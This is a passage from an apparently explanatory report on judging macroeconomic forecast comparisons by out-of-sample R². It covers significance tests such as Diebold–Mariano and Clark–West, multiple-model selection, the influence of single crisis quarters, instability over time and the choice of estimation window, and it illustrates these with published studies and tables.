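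Researchers can also average R² over groups of models, as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues did in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, which came out as a working paper in 2020 and in a journal in 2022. They compared 46 models that differed in four features:

- whether the model was linear
- how it kept a large number of predictors under control
- how it chose its settings, such as the number of lags
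- which errors it minimised in training

They also ran models with and without a large set of predictors. The targets were US industrial production, unemployment, consumer price inflation, housing starts and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates, at horizons of 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months. Each model made a forecast for every month from 1980 to 2017, which gave 456 forecasts for each of the 25 combinations of target and horizon.

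The researchers gave every single forecast its own R²:

**R² of one forecast = 1 − (squared error of that forecast) / (variance of the target over the test period)**

They then regressed these values on the features of the models, with a separate constant for every combination of month, variable and horizon. Each constant absorbs how hard that combination was for all the models to forecast, so the coefficients compare models only within the same combination.

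Although each R² comes from one forecast, the method avoids the short-sample problem because the denominator uses all 456 months and is the same for every forecast in a cell. Within a cell, the average of these R² values equals the cell's R² against the mean of the test period. The regression weights every variable and horizon equally, as an average of R² does.

Nonlinearity was the most valuable feature, raising R² by up to 0.23. It helped most at long horizons and when economic uncertainty was high. More predictors also helped, mostly at long horizons. No alternative for handling many predictors did better on average than a standard factor model, and methods that keep only a few predictors lowered R² by up to 0.20. The method for choosing settings mattered much less. The worst one, which tests settings on only the most recent part of the training data, lowered R² by one to two percentage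 points.

The fourth feature is whether models train on squared error, the kind that R² measures. Support vector regression instead ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared it with kernel ridge regression, which can fit the same nonlinear patterns but minimises squared error. Support vector regression usually gave worse forecasts, mainly in recessions. It also did worse when they scored the forecasts on absolute error, so the mismatch between its training loss and R² cannot be the whole explanation.

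The results were similar with quarterly US data and with Canadian data, although nonlinearity helped less in Canada. But a single coefficient can hide large differences between cells. For industrial production, the most accurate models were linear at 1 and 3 months and nonlinear at 9, 12 and 24 months. With several of the data-poor models, random forests improved forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened forecasts of the other three variables.

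Later studies only partly agree about nonlinearity. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that shrinking coefficients towards zero was essential and that nonlinearity brought only limited gains. It forecast whole probability distributions, so its result does not directly contradict one about point forecasts. *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024), a study of China's GDP growth, attributes the accuracy of its best models to nonlinearity. It takes this explanation from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, so it adds little independent support, and it notes that the best method changed between periods.

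In Goulet Coulombe's 2026 results for the United States, the methods' relative performance also depended on the target. Over 2007–2019, nonlinear methods did well on unemployment. LGB+ cut squared error by about 50 per cent relative to an autoregression two quarters ahead, and a random forest cut it by about 20 per cent four quarters ahead. For GDP growth two quarters ahead, the random forest and the survey of professionals were the only main competitors that beat the autoregression, and the neural networks did worse than the autoregression. For inflation, most of the machine-learning models lost their advantage after 2021.

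## How large a difference must be before it means anything

Two models with the same expected accuracy will almost never get the same out-of-sample R² in a test. One will happen to have slightly smaller errors on the largest surprises and rank first. To judge the difference between them, a reader needs to know how large a difference chance alone would usually produce. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that most researchers report R² without any measure of its uncertainty.

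### The standard error of a gap

Suppose two equally accurate models have errors e₁ and e₂ in each period. Both errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent from one period to the next. Within a period, they have a correlation of ρ with each other, because both models miss many of the same surprises. The gap between their squared errors is a difference of two squares:

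**e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ + e₂)(e₁ − e₂)**

The sum has variance 2σ²(1+ρ) and the difference has variance 2σ²(1−ρ). Because the two errors have equal variances, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and with normal errors that makes them independent. The variance of their product is then the product of their variances, 4σ⁴(1−ρ²). Averaging over P forecasts divides this by P. Taking the square root and dividing by the MSE, σ², gives

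**standard error of the gap, as a share of the MSE = 2√((1 − ρ²)/P)**

If both models are about as accurate as the benchmark and their forecast errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the standard error of the gap in R² over 100 forecasts is about 0.06. A gap of 0.02 is then a third of a standard error, and equally accurate models would show a gap at least that large about three times in four.

Researchers usually ask for a gap of about two standard errors, which chance alone exceeds about one time in 20. A gap of 0.02 equals two standard errors after about 3,900 forecasts, or 325 years of monthly data. The table shows how the number of forecasts needed depends on ρ and the size of the gap.

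| Correlation between the models' errors | Standard error with 100 forecasts | Forecasts needed for a gap of 0.10 | For a gap of 0.05 | For a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 30,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 304 | 1,216 | 7,600 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 156 | 624 | 3,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 32 | 127 | 796 |

Even these numbers are optimistic for planning a test, because a model with a true lead of 0.02 will have a measured lead below 0.02 about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lead, a researcher needs about twice as many forecasts.

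A reader who has both sets of forecasts can work out ρ from the average squared difference between them, which is 2(1−ρ) times the MSE. At ρ = 0.95, that is 10 per cent of the MSE. When two models make nearly the same forecasts, the standard error of the comparison is small, but the models are also unlikely to differ much in accuracy.

The same reasoning gives a standard error for a single R², with ρ now the correlation between the model's errors and the benchmark's:

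**standard error of R² = (1 − R²) × 2√((1 − ρ²)/P)**

An R² of 0.20 from 80 quarterly forecasts, with ρ = 0.8, has a standard error of 0.11. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a more general formula from the variances of the two MSEs and their covariance. They built it for cross-validated data on plants, where observations are not in time order, so it does not allow for errors correlated over time.

Correlation between successive gaps matters at long horizons, where the targets overlap. If overlap is the only source of correlation, it multiplies the variance of the average gap by (2h²+1)/(3h). At 12 months this factor is about 8, so 100 monthly forecasts provide as much evidence as about 12 independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.18.

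### How much data a given gain needs

*Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) simulated pairs of error series with equal variances, up to a million at a time, to find the ratio between the two MSEs that only 5 per cent of pairs exceeded. The table converts these ratios into the R² that the better model would need when the worse model is the benchmark.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Correlation from one period to the next | 20 forecasts | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
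|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The second row is a check on the formula. Ashley's test is one-sided, so a lead must exceed 1.645 standard errors. With that threshold, the formula gives 0.23, 0.16 and 0.11 for 40, 80 and 160 forecasts, close to the simulated values. When the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, the required lead rose considerably if the two models' errors were unrelated, but hardly at all if their correlation was 0.9.

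One of Ashley's real examples uses forecasts of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones share index over 96 quarters, or 24 years. A simple time-series model had an MSE 16 per cent below that of a no-change forecast (an out-of-sample R² of 0.16) and 8 per cent below that of a constant-growth forecast. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large between equally accurate forecasts, was 0.06 for the first comparison, just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, and 0.22 for the second.

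Ashley concluded that fewer than 40 forecasts are unlikely to be enough to show that one model forecasts better than another, and that even with 100, a model typically has to cut MSE by more than 20 per cent. Macroeconomic papers often rank models on much smaller differences.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The formula above assumes normal errors and equal variances. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano's 1995 test needs neither assumption because it estimates the variability of the gap directly from the data. It also works on forecasts whose method is unknown, such as those from surveys. For squared errors, the test has five steps.

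1. For each outcome date, subtract the model's squared error from the benchmark's. The result is the loss differential, which is positive when the model did better.
2. Average the loss differentials. Dividing this average by the benchmark's MSE would give the out-of-sample R².
3. Estimate the long-run variance of the loss differentials. At a horizon of one period this is their ordinary variance. At longer horizons, add twice the covariance between loss differentials one period apart, two periods apart, and so on up to h−1.
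4. Divide the long-run variance by P and take the square root. This is the standard error of the average.
5. Divide the average by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, reject equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level.

A test of one model against another uses the rival's squared errors in place of the benchmark's.

The four-quarter inflation example from the first section had an R² of 0.50. Its loss differentials were 0.75, −1.25, 3.75 and −0.25, with an average of 0.75 and a variance of 3.5. The standard error is √(3.5/4) = 0.94, so the test statistic is 0.80, far below 1.96.

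In short samples the test rejects equal accuracy too often, because it tends to underestimate the long-run variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

**√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/P) / P)**

They also replaced the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with P−1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold when P is small. In the example, the corrected statistic is 0.69, below the threshold of 3.18. The p-value is about 0.54, so a model no better than the benchmark would get a result at least this far from zero more than half the time.

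The correction matters most when the horizon is long relative to the sample. With 100 forecasts, a statistic of 2.20 becomes 2.19 at one month, 1.95 at 12 months and 1.68 at 24 months. Only the one-month result is significant, because the threshold is 1.98.

Researchers must also choose a weight for each covariance in step 3. Equal weights can produce a negative estimate of the variance, even though a true variance cannot be negative. A common alternative, the Bartlett method, avoids this by giving less weight to covariances between dates that are further apart.

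### When the benchmark stays wrong for years

The test assumes that the correlation between loss differentials dies out quickly. This is reasonable for good forecasts, but a naive benchmark can miss in the same direction for years. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) studied this case in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*.

Coroneo and Iacone simulated an outcome that depended on a slowly changing predictor. One forecast used the predictor but left out the constant term, and the other was the long-run mean. In one set of simulations, they chose the constant so that both forecasts were equally accurate. In another, they gave the predictor-based forecast a fixed MSE advantage. The table shows how often the test rejected equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level with 50 forecasts and one common setting for the long-run variance.

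| Persistence of the predictor | Forecasts equally accurate | One forecast more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 47% |

The test works well when there is no persistence. At a persistence of 0.8 or more, it rejects about equally often whether or not the forecasts differ, so its result is almost uninformative. Including covariances at longer lags reduces false rejections but makes real differences harder to detect.

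Coroneo and Iacone compared an AR(1) forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent, the central bank's target, over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Inflation stayed below target for much of the period, so the constant forecast was too high for long stretches. Their MSEs imply that the AR(1) had an R² of 0.90 against the constant one quarter ahead and 0.50 four quarters ahead.

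The test statistic for forecasts four quarters ahead was significant, at 2.70, when the long-run variance included covariances only one quarter back. It fell to 1.90 and was no longer significant when the variance included covariances up to five quarters back. Under the most cautious settings of a second method, even the R² of 0.90 one quarter ahead was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

Oddly, it may be harder to show convincingly that a good forecast beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a decent one. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking how persistent the loss differentials are before trusting the test. If the benchmark's errors are persistent, a large R² can also come from only one or two long episodes.

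### Models that contain the benchmark

Macroeconomists often compare a benchmark with a larger model that contains it, a pair statisticians call nested. For example, an autoregression that includes unemployment becomes a plain autoregression if the coefficient on unemployment is zero.

Estimating the coefficient of a useless extra predictor makes the expected out-of-sample R² negative, as in the 40-observation example in the first section. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, derived a formula for nested regressions with an expanding window that shows how large this effect is. Suppose that the errors have constant variance and no correlation over time, that q extra predictors are useless, and that the first estimation uses a share s of the data. Their formula then implies

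**expected R² ≈ q × ln(s) / P**

If the first estimation uses 120 of 200 quarters, s is 0.6, ln(s) is −0.51 and P is 80. Each useless predictor then lowers the expected R² by about 0.0064, so ten lower it by about 0.064.

In 2007, Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a test that allows for this handicap. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecasts of the benchmark and the larger model, and u₁ and u₂ their errors. If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model's forecast is the benchmark's plus noise, and the noise raises its expected squared error by the average of (f₁ − f₂)². Clark and West subtract this amount, so that the adjusted loss differential in each period is

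**u₁² − [u₂² − (f₁ − f₂)²]**

The Clark–West test is a test of whether the average of u₁² − u₂² + (f₁ − f₂)² is greater than zero, where f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts from the benchmark and the larger model, and u₁ and u₂ are their errors. Since f₁ − f₂ equals u₂ − u₁, the expression simplifies to 2u₁(u₁ − u₂). Its average is positive when the larger model tends to move the forecast in the direction of the benchmark's error, even if it moves it too far.

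Suppose the benchmark has an MSE of 1.00, the larger model has an MSE of 1.02, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.06. The R² is −0.02, but the average adjusted loss differential is 1.00 − (1.02 − 0.06) = 0.04. With 456 monthly forecasts and normal errors, the test statistic is about 1.7. This exceeds the one-sided 5 per cent critical value of 1.645, so the result is significant even though the larger model forecast less accurately.

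The two results are compatible because the predictor contained useful information, but the larger model's forecasts responded too strongly to it. In this example, a forecaster who had moved only a third of the way from the benchmark's forecast to the larger model's would have had an MSE of about 0.993, slightly below the benchmark's.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Clark and McCracken distinguish between two questions that a test might answer. The first is whether the larger model would forecast better in the population, where its true coefficients are known. The second is whether it forecasts better in a finite sample, with coefficients estimated from the available data. For nested models, the population question amounts to asking whether the extra coefficients are zero. The Clark–West test addresses that question, so it can reject equal population accuracy in favour of the larger model even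 when its forecasts were worse.

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White argued in 2006 for testing the whole forecasting method, including the length of the estimation window and the noise in the coefficients. If the window has a fixed length, the noise does not disappear as more data arrive, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic can compare even nested models. The approach does not cover expanding windows, and McCracken showed in 2020 that it can fail when researchers estimate the coefficients only once, because the result may then always depend on the first few observations.

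In a 2015 article about the test's first 20 years, Diebold objected to how economists were using it. The test was meant for comparing forecasts, whatever their source. He argued that researchers comparing models should usually use the full sample, because holding out data wastes information and gives little protection against overfitting. Hansen and Timmermann supported the point about waste by showing that, for nested regressions, the out-of-sample statistic is approximately an ordinary full-sample test statistic minus the same statistic for the initial estimation period, plus a constant. Conventional tests on the full sample would therefore detect a useful predictor more often.

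This argument is strongest for small linear regressions, which have well-understood full-sample tests. A random forest has no comparable standard test, and it can fit its training data almost perfectly, so held-out errors are more useful for evaluating it.

The right test depends on what the researcher wants to know. Out-of-sample R² includes the error from estimating the coefficients, so it is a finite-sample measure, and the Diebold–Mariano test matches it more closely than the Clark–West test does. A significant Clark–West test supports the claim that unemployment helps predict inflation, for example, but does not justify ranking a model with unemployment above the benchmark for practical use.

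A forecaster who has to pick one of two models does not need a statistically significant difference between them. If nothing else favours either model, the one with the lower MSE is still the better guess. Significance matters when someone claims that the more accurate model will stay ahead.

### Choosing the best of many

All the tests so far assume that the researcher chose the two forecasts before seeing the results. They don't account for picking the highest score from a table. If ten models are all exactly as accurate as the benchmark and their measured leads over it are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten tests will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The largest of the ten leads will be about 1.5 standard errors on average, which is an R² of about 0.09 if the standard error is 0.06. Real models share errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but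 it does not disappear.

A simple remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. This is too strict when the models are similar, because ten nearly identical models do not offer ten separate chances of a lucky win. Three methods account for this similarity.

White's reality check tests whether any of the models is better than the benchmark. The test statistic is the largest average loss differential among them. To see how large this would be by chance, the researcher builds many artificial samples by drawing blocks of dates at random from the test period, and adjusts them so that no model has a true advantage. Each sample uses the same dates for every model, which preserves the correlation between their errors. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose largest average loss differential exceeds the one in the real data.

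The reality check loses power when the list includes poor models, because a very erratic model can produce large averages by chance. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and discounting models that are clearly worse than the benchmark.

The model confidence set compares models without a benchmark. It tests whether all the models are equally accurate and, if the test rejects this, removes the worst model and tests the rest again until it no longer rejects. At a 90 per cent confidence level, the remaining set should contain the best model in about nine out of ten studies. The set shrinks to one model when that model is clearly more accurate than the others, and keeps every model when the test finds no significant difference between them.

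Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, tested how much protection such methods give. The free forecasting application of the same name trains ten models, including random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. Gogas ran it on 400 simulated data sets, each with 300 months of data and a 60-month test period. In half of them, the target was a random walk, for which no model can beat the no-change forecast. In the other half, a predictor explained 5 or 30 per cent of the variance of the monthly change. The table shows how often a model counted as beating the random walk under each rule.

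| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal (5%) | Strong signal (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten in the test period has a lower RMSE | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen on training data has a lower RMSE | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
| The same, with a significant Diebold–Mariano test | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |
| Clark–West test of the chosen model is significant | 7% | 13% | 23% | 85% |
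| Reality check is significant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Superior predictive ability test is significant | 1% | 5% | 9% | 43% |

In about a third of the random-walk data sets, at least one of the ten models beat the best possible forecast. Choosing the model in advance on the training data reduced these false successes to between a fifth and a quarter, and requiring a significant test result almost eliminated them. The chosen model also had an ordinary R² of at least 0.5 in more than 90 per cent of the random-walk data sets, because ordinary R² compares the model with a mean, which is easy to beat when a series wanders.

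This protection also makes real skill harder to detect. With 60 forecasts, the Diebold–Mariano rule detected the strong signal in only 36 per cent of data sets and the weak one in 5 per cent. The reality check detected neither signal in any data set. The test of superior predictive ability best balanced detecting signals against avoiding false positives. The Clark–West test was much better at detecting the strong signal, but it gave false positives too often when the predictors were random walks. An insignificant result from five years of monthly data is therefore weak evidence that a model has no skill.

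The simulation also exposed a fault in the software. When no model beat the benchmark, earlier versions reported a p-value near 0 for the superior predictive ability test instead of 1. They therefore indicated superior predictive ability in 22 per cent of one set of random-walk data and 32 per cent of the other. Gogas had already checked the test against reference software, but only on cases in which at least one model beat the benchmark.

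Gogas also forecast the US unemployment rate, testing on data from 2010 to 2025. At 12 months, gradient boosting had an RMSE 19 per cent below that of the no-change forecast, equivalent to an R² of 0.35. The linear regression that the software had selected on earlier data had an R² of −0.35. The test of superior predictive ability gave a p-value of 0.12, and all ten models stayed in the 90 per cent model confidence set.

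Tree-based models from another software library also beat the no-change forecast at that horizon, which makes a real advantage more plausible. But both sets of models were tested on the same months, including April 2020, when unemployment jumped, so the second result is not independent evidence. Gogas treats the advantage as a hypothesis to test on new data.

### Many wins, few significant ones

In the MACROCAST study, for example, Carriero and colleagues scored their network's forecasts of the 123 series against an AR(1). They used about 300 forecast origins from August 1999 to December 2024 and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table gives the median relative RMSE across the series and the corresponding R².

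| Horizon | Median relative RMSE | Equivalent R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.971 | 0.057 |
| 3 months | 0.987 | 0.026 |
| 6 months | 0.992 | 0.016 |
| 9 months | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| 12 months | 0.995 | 0.010 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 86 per cent of the series at one month and about 75 per cent at 12 months. Carriero and colleagues also ran a Diebold–Mariano test for each series, with the short-sample correction and a lenient one-sided threshold of 10 per cent. More than half of the series passed for the current month and one month ahead, but half or fewer passed at every longer horizon.

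The formula at the start of this section gives similar results. With 300 forecasts and a correlation of 0.95 between the two models' errors, the standard error is about 0.036. The median gain at one month is about 1.6 standard errors, above the 1.28 that a one-sided test at 10 per cent requires. It falls to about 0.7 at three months and about 0.3 at 12 months. The actual correlation differs between series, so this is only a rough guide.

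Together, the wins are still stronger evidence than any single test. If MACROCAST and the AR(1) were equally accurate and the series were independent, MACROCAST would win on about 61 of the 123 series and rarely on more than 73. It won on about 92 at 12 months. But the series are far from independent. Ten of them measure housing starts or building permits, nationally or by region, so one housing cycle can produce several wins. Carriero and colleagues caution that counting significant series is only a summary, not a joint test.

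A larger gain in R² can be less statistically significant than a smaller one. For unemployment one month ahead, a rival neural network called Moirai had an R² of 0.33 against the AR(1), and MACROCAST had 0.08. Yet MACROCAST's gain was significant at the 5 per cent level, and Moirai's only at 10 per cent. This is probably because MACROCAST's forecasts stayed closer to the AR(1)'s, which made the two sets of errors more correlated and the standard error smaller. A ranking by p-value would put MACROCAST first, although Moirai's forecasts were much more accurate over the period.

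The tests also compare each model only with the AR(1), not with the other models. At 12 months, the median relative RMSE was 0.995 for MACROCAST and 0.996 for Chronos-2, a much larger neural network. That is a gap of about 0.002 in R². Even if the two networks' errors had a correlation of 0.99, a single series would need almost 80,000 months of data for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

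## When a few quarters decide the result

A simple benchmark forecast of a macroeconomic variable misses by a little in most quarters and by several times as much in a recession or an inflation surge. Squaring the errors widens the difference, so an R² from ten years of data may depend mainly on one or two quarters.

### One quarter in forty

Suppose a benchmark forecast of GDP growth misses by 1 percentage point in each of 39 ordinary quarters and by 6 points in one crisis quarter. A model misses by 0.95 points in every ordinary quarter. The table gives the model's R² for three possible misses in the crisis quarter.

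| Model's miss in the crisis | Model's total squared error | Benchmark's total squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 60.2 | 75 | 0.20 |
| 6 points | 71.2 | 75 | 0.05 |
| 7 points | 84.2 | 75 | −0.12 |

The crisis quarter accounts for 36 of the benchmark's total squared error of 75, or 48 per cent. The model's gains in the other 39 quarters add up to only 3.8, so missing the crisis quarter by 6.31 points instead of 6 would cancel them. Without the crisis quarter, R² is 0.10 in all three rows. With absolute errors, the crisis quarter accounts for only 13 per cent of the benchmark's total, and the model beats the benchmark even if it misses that quarter by 7 points.

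Squared error is the right measure for someone who suffers 36 times as much harm from a six-point miss as from a one-point miss. But the sample has only one crisis quarter, which is little evidence about how the model will do in the next crisis.

### Plotting the score over time

Welch and Goyal, in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, popularised a plot that makes such quarters easy to find. At each date, the height of the line is the running total of the loss differentials:

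**height at date T = sum, over all dates up to T, of (benchmark's squared error − model's squared error)**

The line rises when the model is more accurate than the benchmark and falls when it is less accurate. Its final height is the R² for the whole period times the benchmark's total squared error, so it ends above zero if that R² is positive. The change in height between any two dates shows which forecast was more accurate over that period, so readers can choose their own test period.

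Suppose the crisis in the example comes in quarter 20 and the model misses it by 7 points. The line climbs slowly to 1.9 over the first 19 quarters, drops by 13 in one step, and then climbs slowly to end at −9.2. A reader who saw only the R² of −0.12 would not know that the model was more accurate than the benchmark in 39 of the 40 quarters.

The slope is in squared units, so the same proportional gain produces a steeper line when the benchmark's errors are large. The R² for one stretch of the plot is the change in height divided by the benchmark's total squared error over that stretch.

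Welch and Goyal drew such plots for models of the equity premium (the return on shares above a safe interest rate), most of which had predicted poorly for 30 years. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with 29 variables from 26 later papers, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of these variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample.

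### Why accuracy comes and goes

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, surveys the evidence that forecasting performance changes over time. In one example, forecasts of inflation two quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters were too low during the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test for systematic errors found none in either set, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.80, because the early and late errors cancelled out. When Rossi repeated the test in rolling windows, it found systematic errors in both.

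Comparisons between two models can have the same problem. Uncovered interest parity is the theory that the gap between two countries' interest rates predicts their exchange rate. For the pound against the dollar, forecasts from this theory had an MSE of 0.0249, against 0.0245 for a random walk, so their R² was −0.02. But they were significantly better than the random walk in the mid-1980s and lost their advantage afterwards.

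Rossi reached that result with the fluctuation test, which she and Raffaella Giacomini developed. The researcher calculates a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's in each rolling window of forecasts, takes the largest value, and compares it with a critical value that accounts for the search over windows. The test can detect an advantage that lasted only a few years, which an average over the whole sample would hide.

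Rossi shows that a change in the underlying economic relationship is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast accuracy. Suppose that the outcome is βx + ε, where x is a known predictor and ε is noise with a variance of 1. The benchmark always forecasts zero, and the model forecasts βx with the correct β of 1. If x has a variance of 1, the benchmark's MSE is 2, the model's is 1 and the R² is 0.50. If the variance of x then falls to 0.25, the R² falls to 0.20, although β is the same. Conversely, a change in β can leave accuracy unchanged if a change in the variance of x or ε offsets it. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to test accuracy over time instead of testing for breaks in the coefficients.

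Rossi cites Allan Timmermann's argument that in financial markets, other forecasters quickly adopt a successful method, and their trading then removes the pattern it relied on. An apparent relationship may also have been a fluke that researchers found by trying many predictors. In either case, a plot of cumulative differences would probably rise until about the time of publication and then flatten or fall.

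### The estimation window

A researcher can also change the result by choosing a different estimation window. Short windows adapt faster after a break and long ones give more precise estimates, but the choice also affects which dates are in the test period. With 200 observations, lengthening the window from 30 to 170 cuts the number of forecasts to score from 170 to 30, which may drop a whole recession from the test.

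Researchers have chosen very different window sizes for the same problem. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists studies of exchange rates with windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and others with 42, 45, 59 and 104 quarters. Most studies report only one window. A researcher may miss real predictive ability by picking a window arbitrarily, or find predictive ability that does not exist by trying several and reporting the best.

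Rossi and Inoue measured the second danger in simulations with 200 observations, where no model was truly better. A test at the 5 per cent level should have given a false positive in 5 per cent of trials. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most favourable result, they got false positives in 17.5 to 25.3 per cent of trials, depending on the test. Trying only five windows still gave a rate above 13 per cent, and much larger samples did not solve the problem.

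Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window in a wide range and use either the largest value or the average, with critical values adjusted for trying many windows. If neither model is a special case of the other and the windows run from 15 to 85 per cent of the sample, the largest statistic has to exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96.

Rossi and Inoue applied this to exchange rates from 1973 to early 2008. With a single window of 120 months, interest parity beat the random walk significantly for Canada and Italy. When they used all the windows, the evidence for predictability was stronger despite the stricter threshold, and it appeared mostly at short windows. They suggest that the relationships were unstable, which favours short windows. However, they used a test for nested models, which can show that a predictor contains information even when its forecasts have a negative R².

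### What to do about 2020

A single month of the pandemic can decide a comparison based on out-of-sample R². The US unemployment rate rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020. Suppose a benchmark for unemployment one month ahead usually misses by 0.2 points. Its squared errors over 38 years of monthly forecasts add up to about 18, and a ten-point miss in April 2020 adds 100. A model that missed April by nine points instead would lower the total by 19, more than it could by forecasting every other month perfectly.

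Researchers differ on whether to include the months of the 2020 shock. Carriero and colleagues left out the first half of 2020, while Gogas kept April 2020. In a study of risk and return in forecasting, Goulet Coulombe left out 2020 so that the shock would not distort the estimates.

The argument for excluding the lockdown months is that no model of past economic data could have predicted the lockdowns, so the errors in those months are mostly noise. The argument against it is that researchers choose the excluded dates after seeing the data, and the choice affects the score. A forecaster working at the time also could not have skipped those months. The R² from a study that excludes them measures accuracy only in more ordinary times.

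The result also depends on when the excluded period ends. Goulet Coulombe reports a related exercise that leaves out 2020 for GDP but keeps 2021 and 2022. For GDP four quarters ahead, a neural network and BART, which sums many small decision trees, both had a relative RMSE of 0.88 over 2007–2019. Adding the eight quarters of 2021 and 2022, for a total of 60, raised the neural network's relative RMSE to 1.46 and lowered BART's to 0.81. The neural network's R² fell from 0.23 to −1.13.

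### One study, two samples

Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ study (May 2026) shows how much a ranking can change between periods. LGB+ starts from the average of the training data and improves the forecast in many small steps. Each step fits a small decision tree and a single-variable regression to the remaining errors, tests both on observations held out of that step, and keeps the better one. A variant that needs less computation alternates between a block of trees and one linear correction.

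The study forecasts US GDP growth, unemployment, consumer price inflation, industrial production, housing starts and the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates. It uses separate models to forecast one, two and four quarters ahead. The predictors come from FRED-QD, a public database of quarterly US series, and include lags, moving averages and four factors. Goulet Coulombe delays 37 series that agencies publish late, so that the models use only figures available at the time, and re-estimates every model every two years.

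The competitors are a factor model, ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, a random forest, ordinary boosted trees, neural networks, the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial data. The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags.

The first test period covers the 51 quarters from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The second ends in early 2025 and starts in 2021 for inflation, housing starts and the interest rate gap (17 quarters), but in 2022 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production (13 quarters). Goulet Coulombe starts later for these last three to avoid the extreme movements just after the pandemic. The table gives the RMSE of LGB+ relative to the autoregression, so figures below 1 mean that LGB+ was more accurate.

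| Target | 1 quarter, before | 1 quarter, after | 2 quarters, before | 2 quarters, after | 4 quarters, before | 4 quarters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 1.69 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| GDP growth | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Housing starts | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
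| Inflation | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Interest rate gap | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.95 |

LGB+ beat the autoregression in eight of the 18 cells before the pandemic and in eight afterwards, but only one cell, housing starts one quarter ahead, is in both groups. The winner changed in 14 of the 18 cells. For unemployment one quarter ahead, the R² fell from 0.55 to −0.94.

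The unemployment result has a plausible economic explanation. Before the pandemic, LGB+ relied mainly on past unemployment, new claims for unemployment benefit and banks' willingness to lend. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, several indicators that had preceded earlier recessions pointed to another one that did not happen. LGB+ forecast too large a rise in unemployment, and the ordinary boosted trees forecast an even larger one. Goulet Coulombe found that only the survey forecasters avoided predicting a recession.

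### When the benchmark fails

Goulet Coulombe warns against reading the later ratios for unemployment and industrial production as evidence of high accuracy. When the autoregression breaks down, any model that avoids the worst errors looks good by comparison. The ratio falls because its denominator, the failing benchmark's MSE, is large, although Goulet Coulombe attributes the effect to a small denominator.

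The warning is sound, but unemployment is a poor example of it. In the later sample, 20 of the 24 ratios for unemployment (eight competing forecasts at three horizons) are above 1, which means the autoregression was usually more accurate.

The warning applies much better to forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead. In the later sample, eight of the ten models had an R² between 0.43 and 0.72 relative to the autoregression, although most of them were less accurate than it one and two quarters ahead. Ordinary boosted trees improved on the autoregression less, with an R² of 0.23, and the factor model, which uses the same four lags of GDP, did not improve on it.

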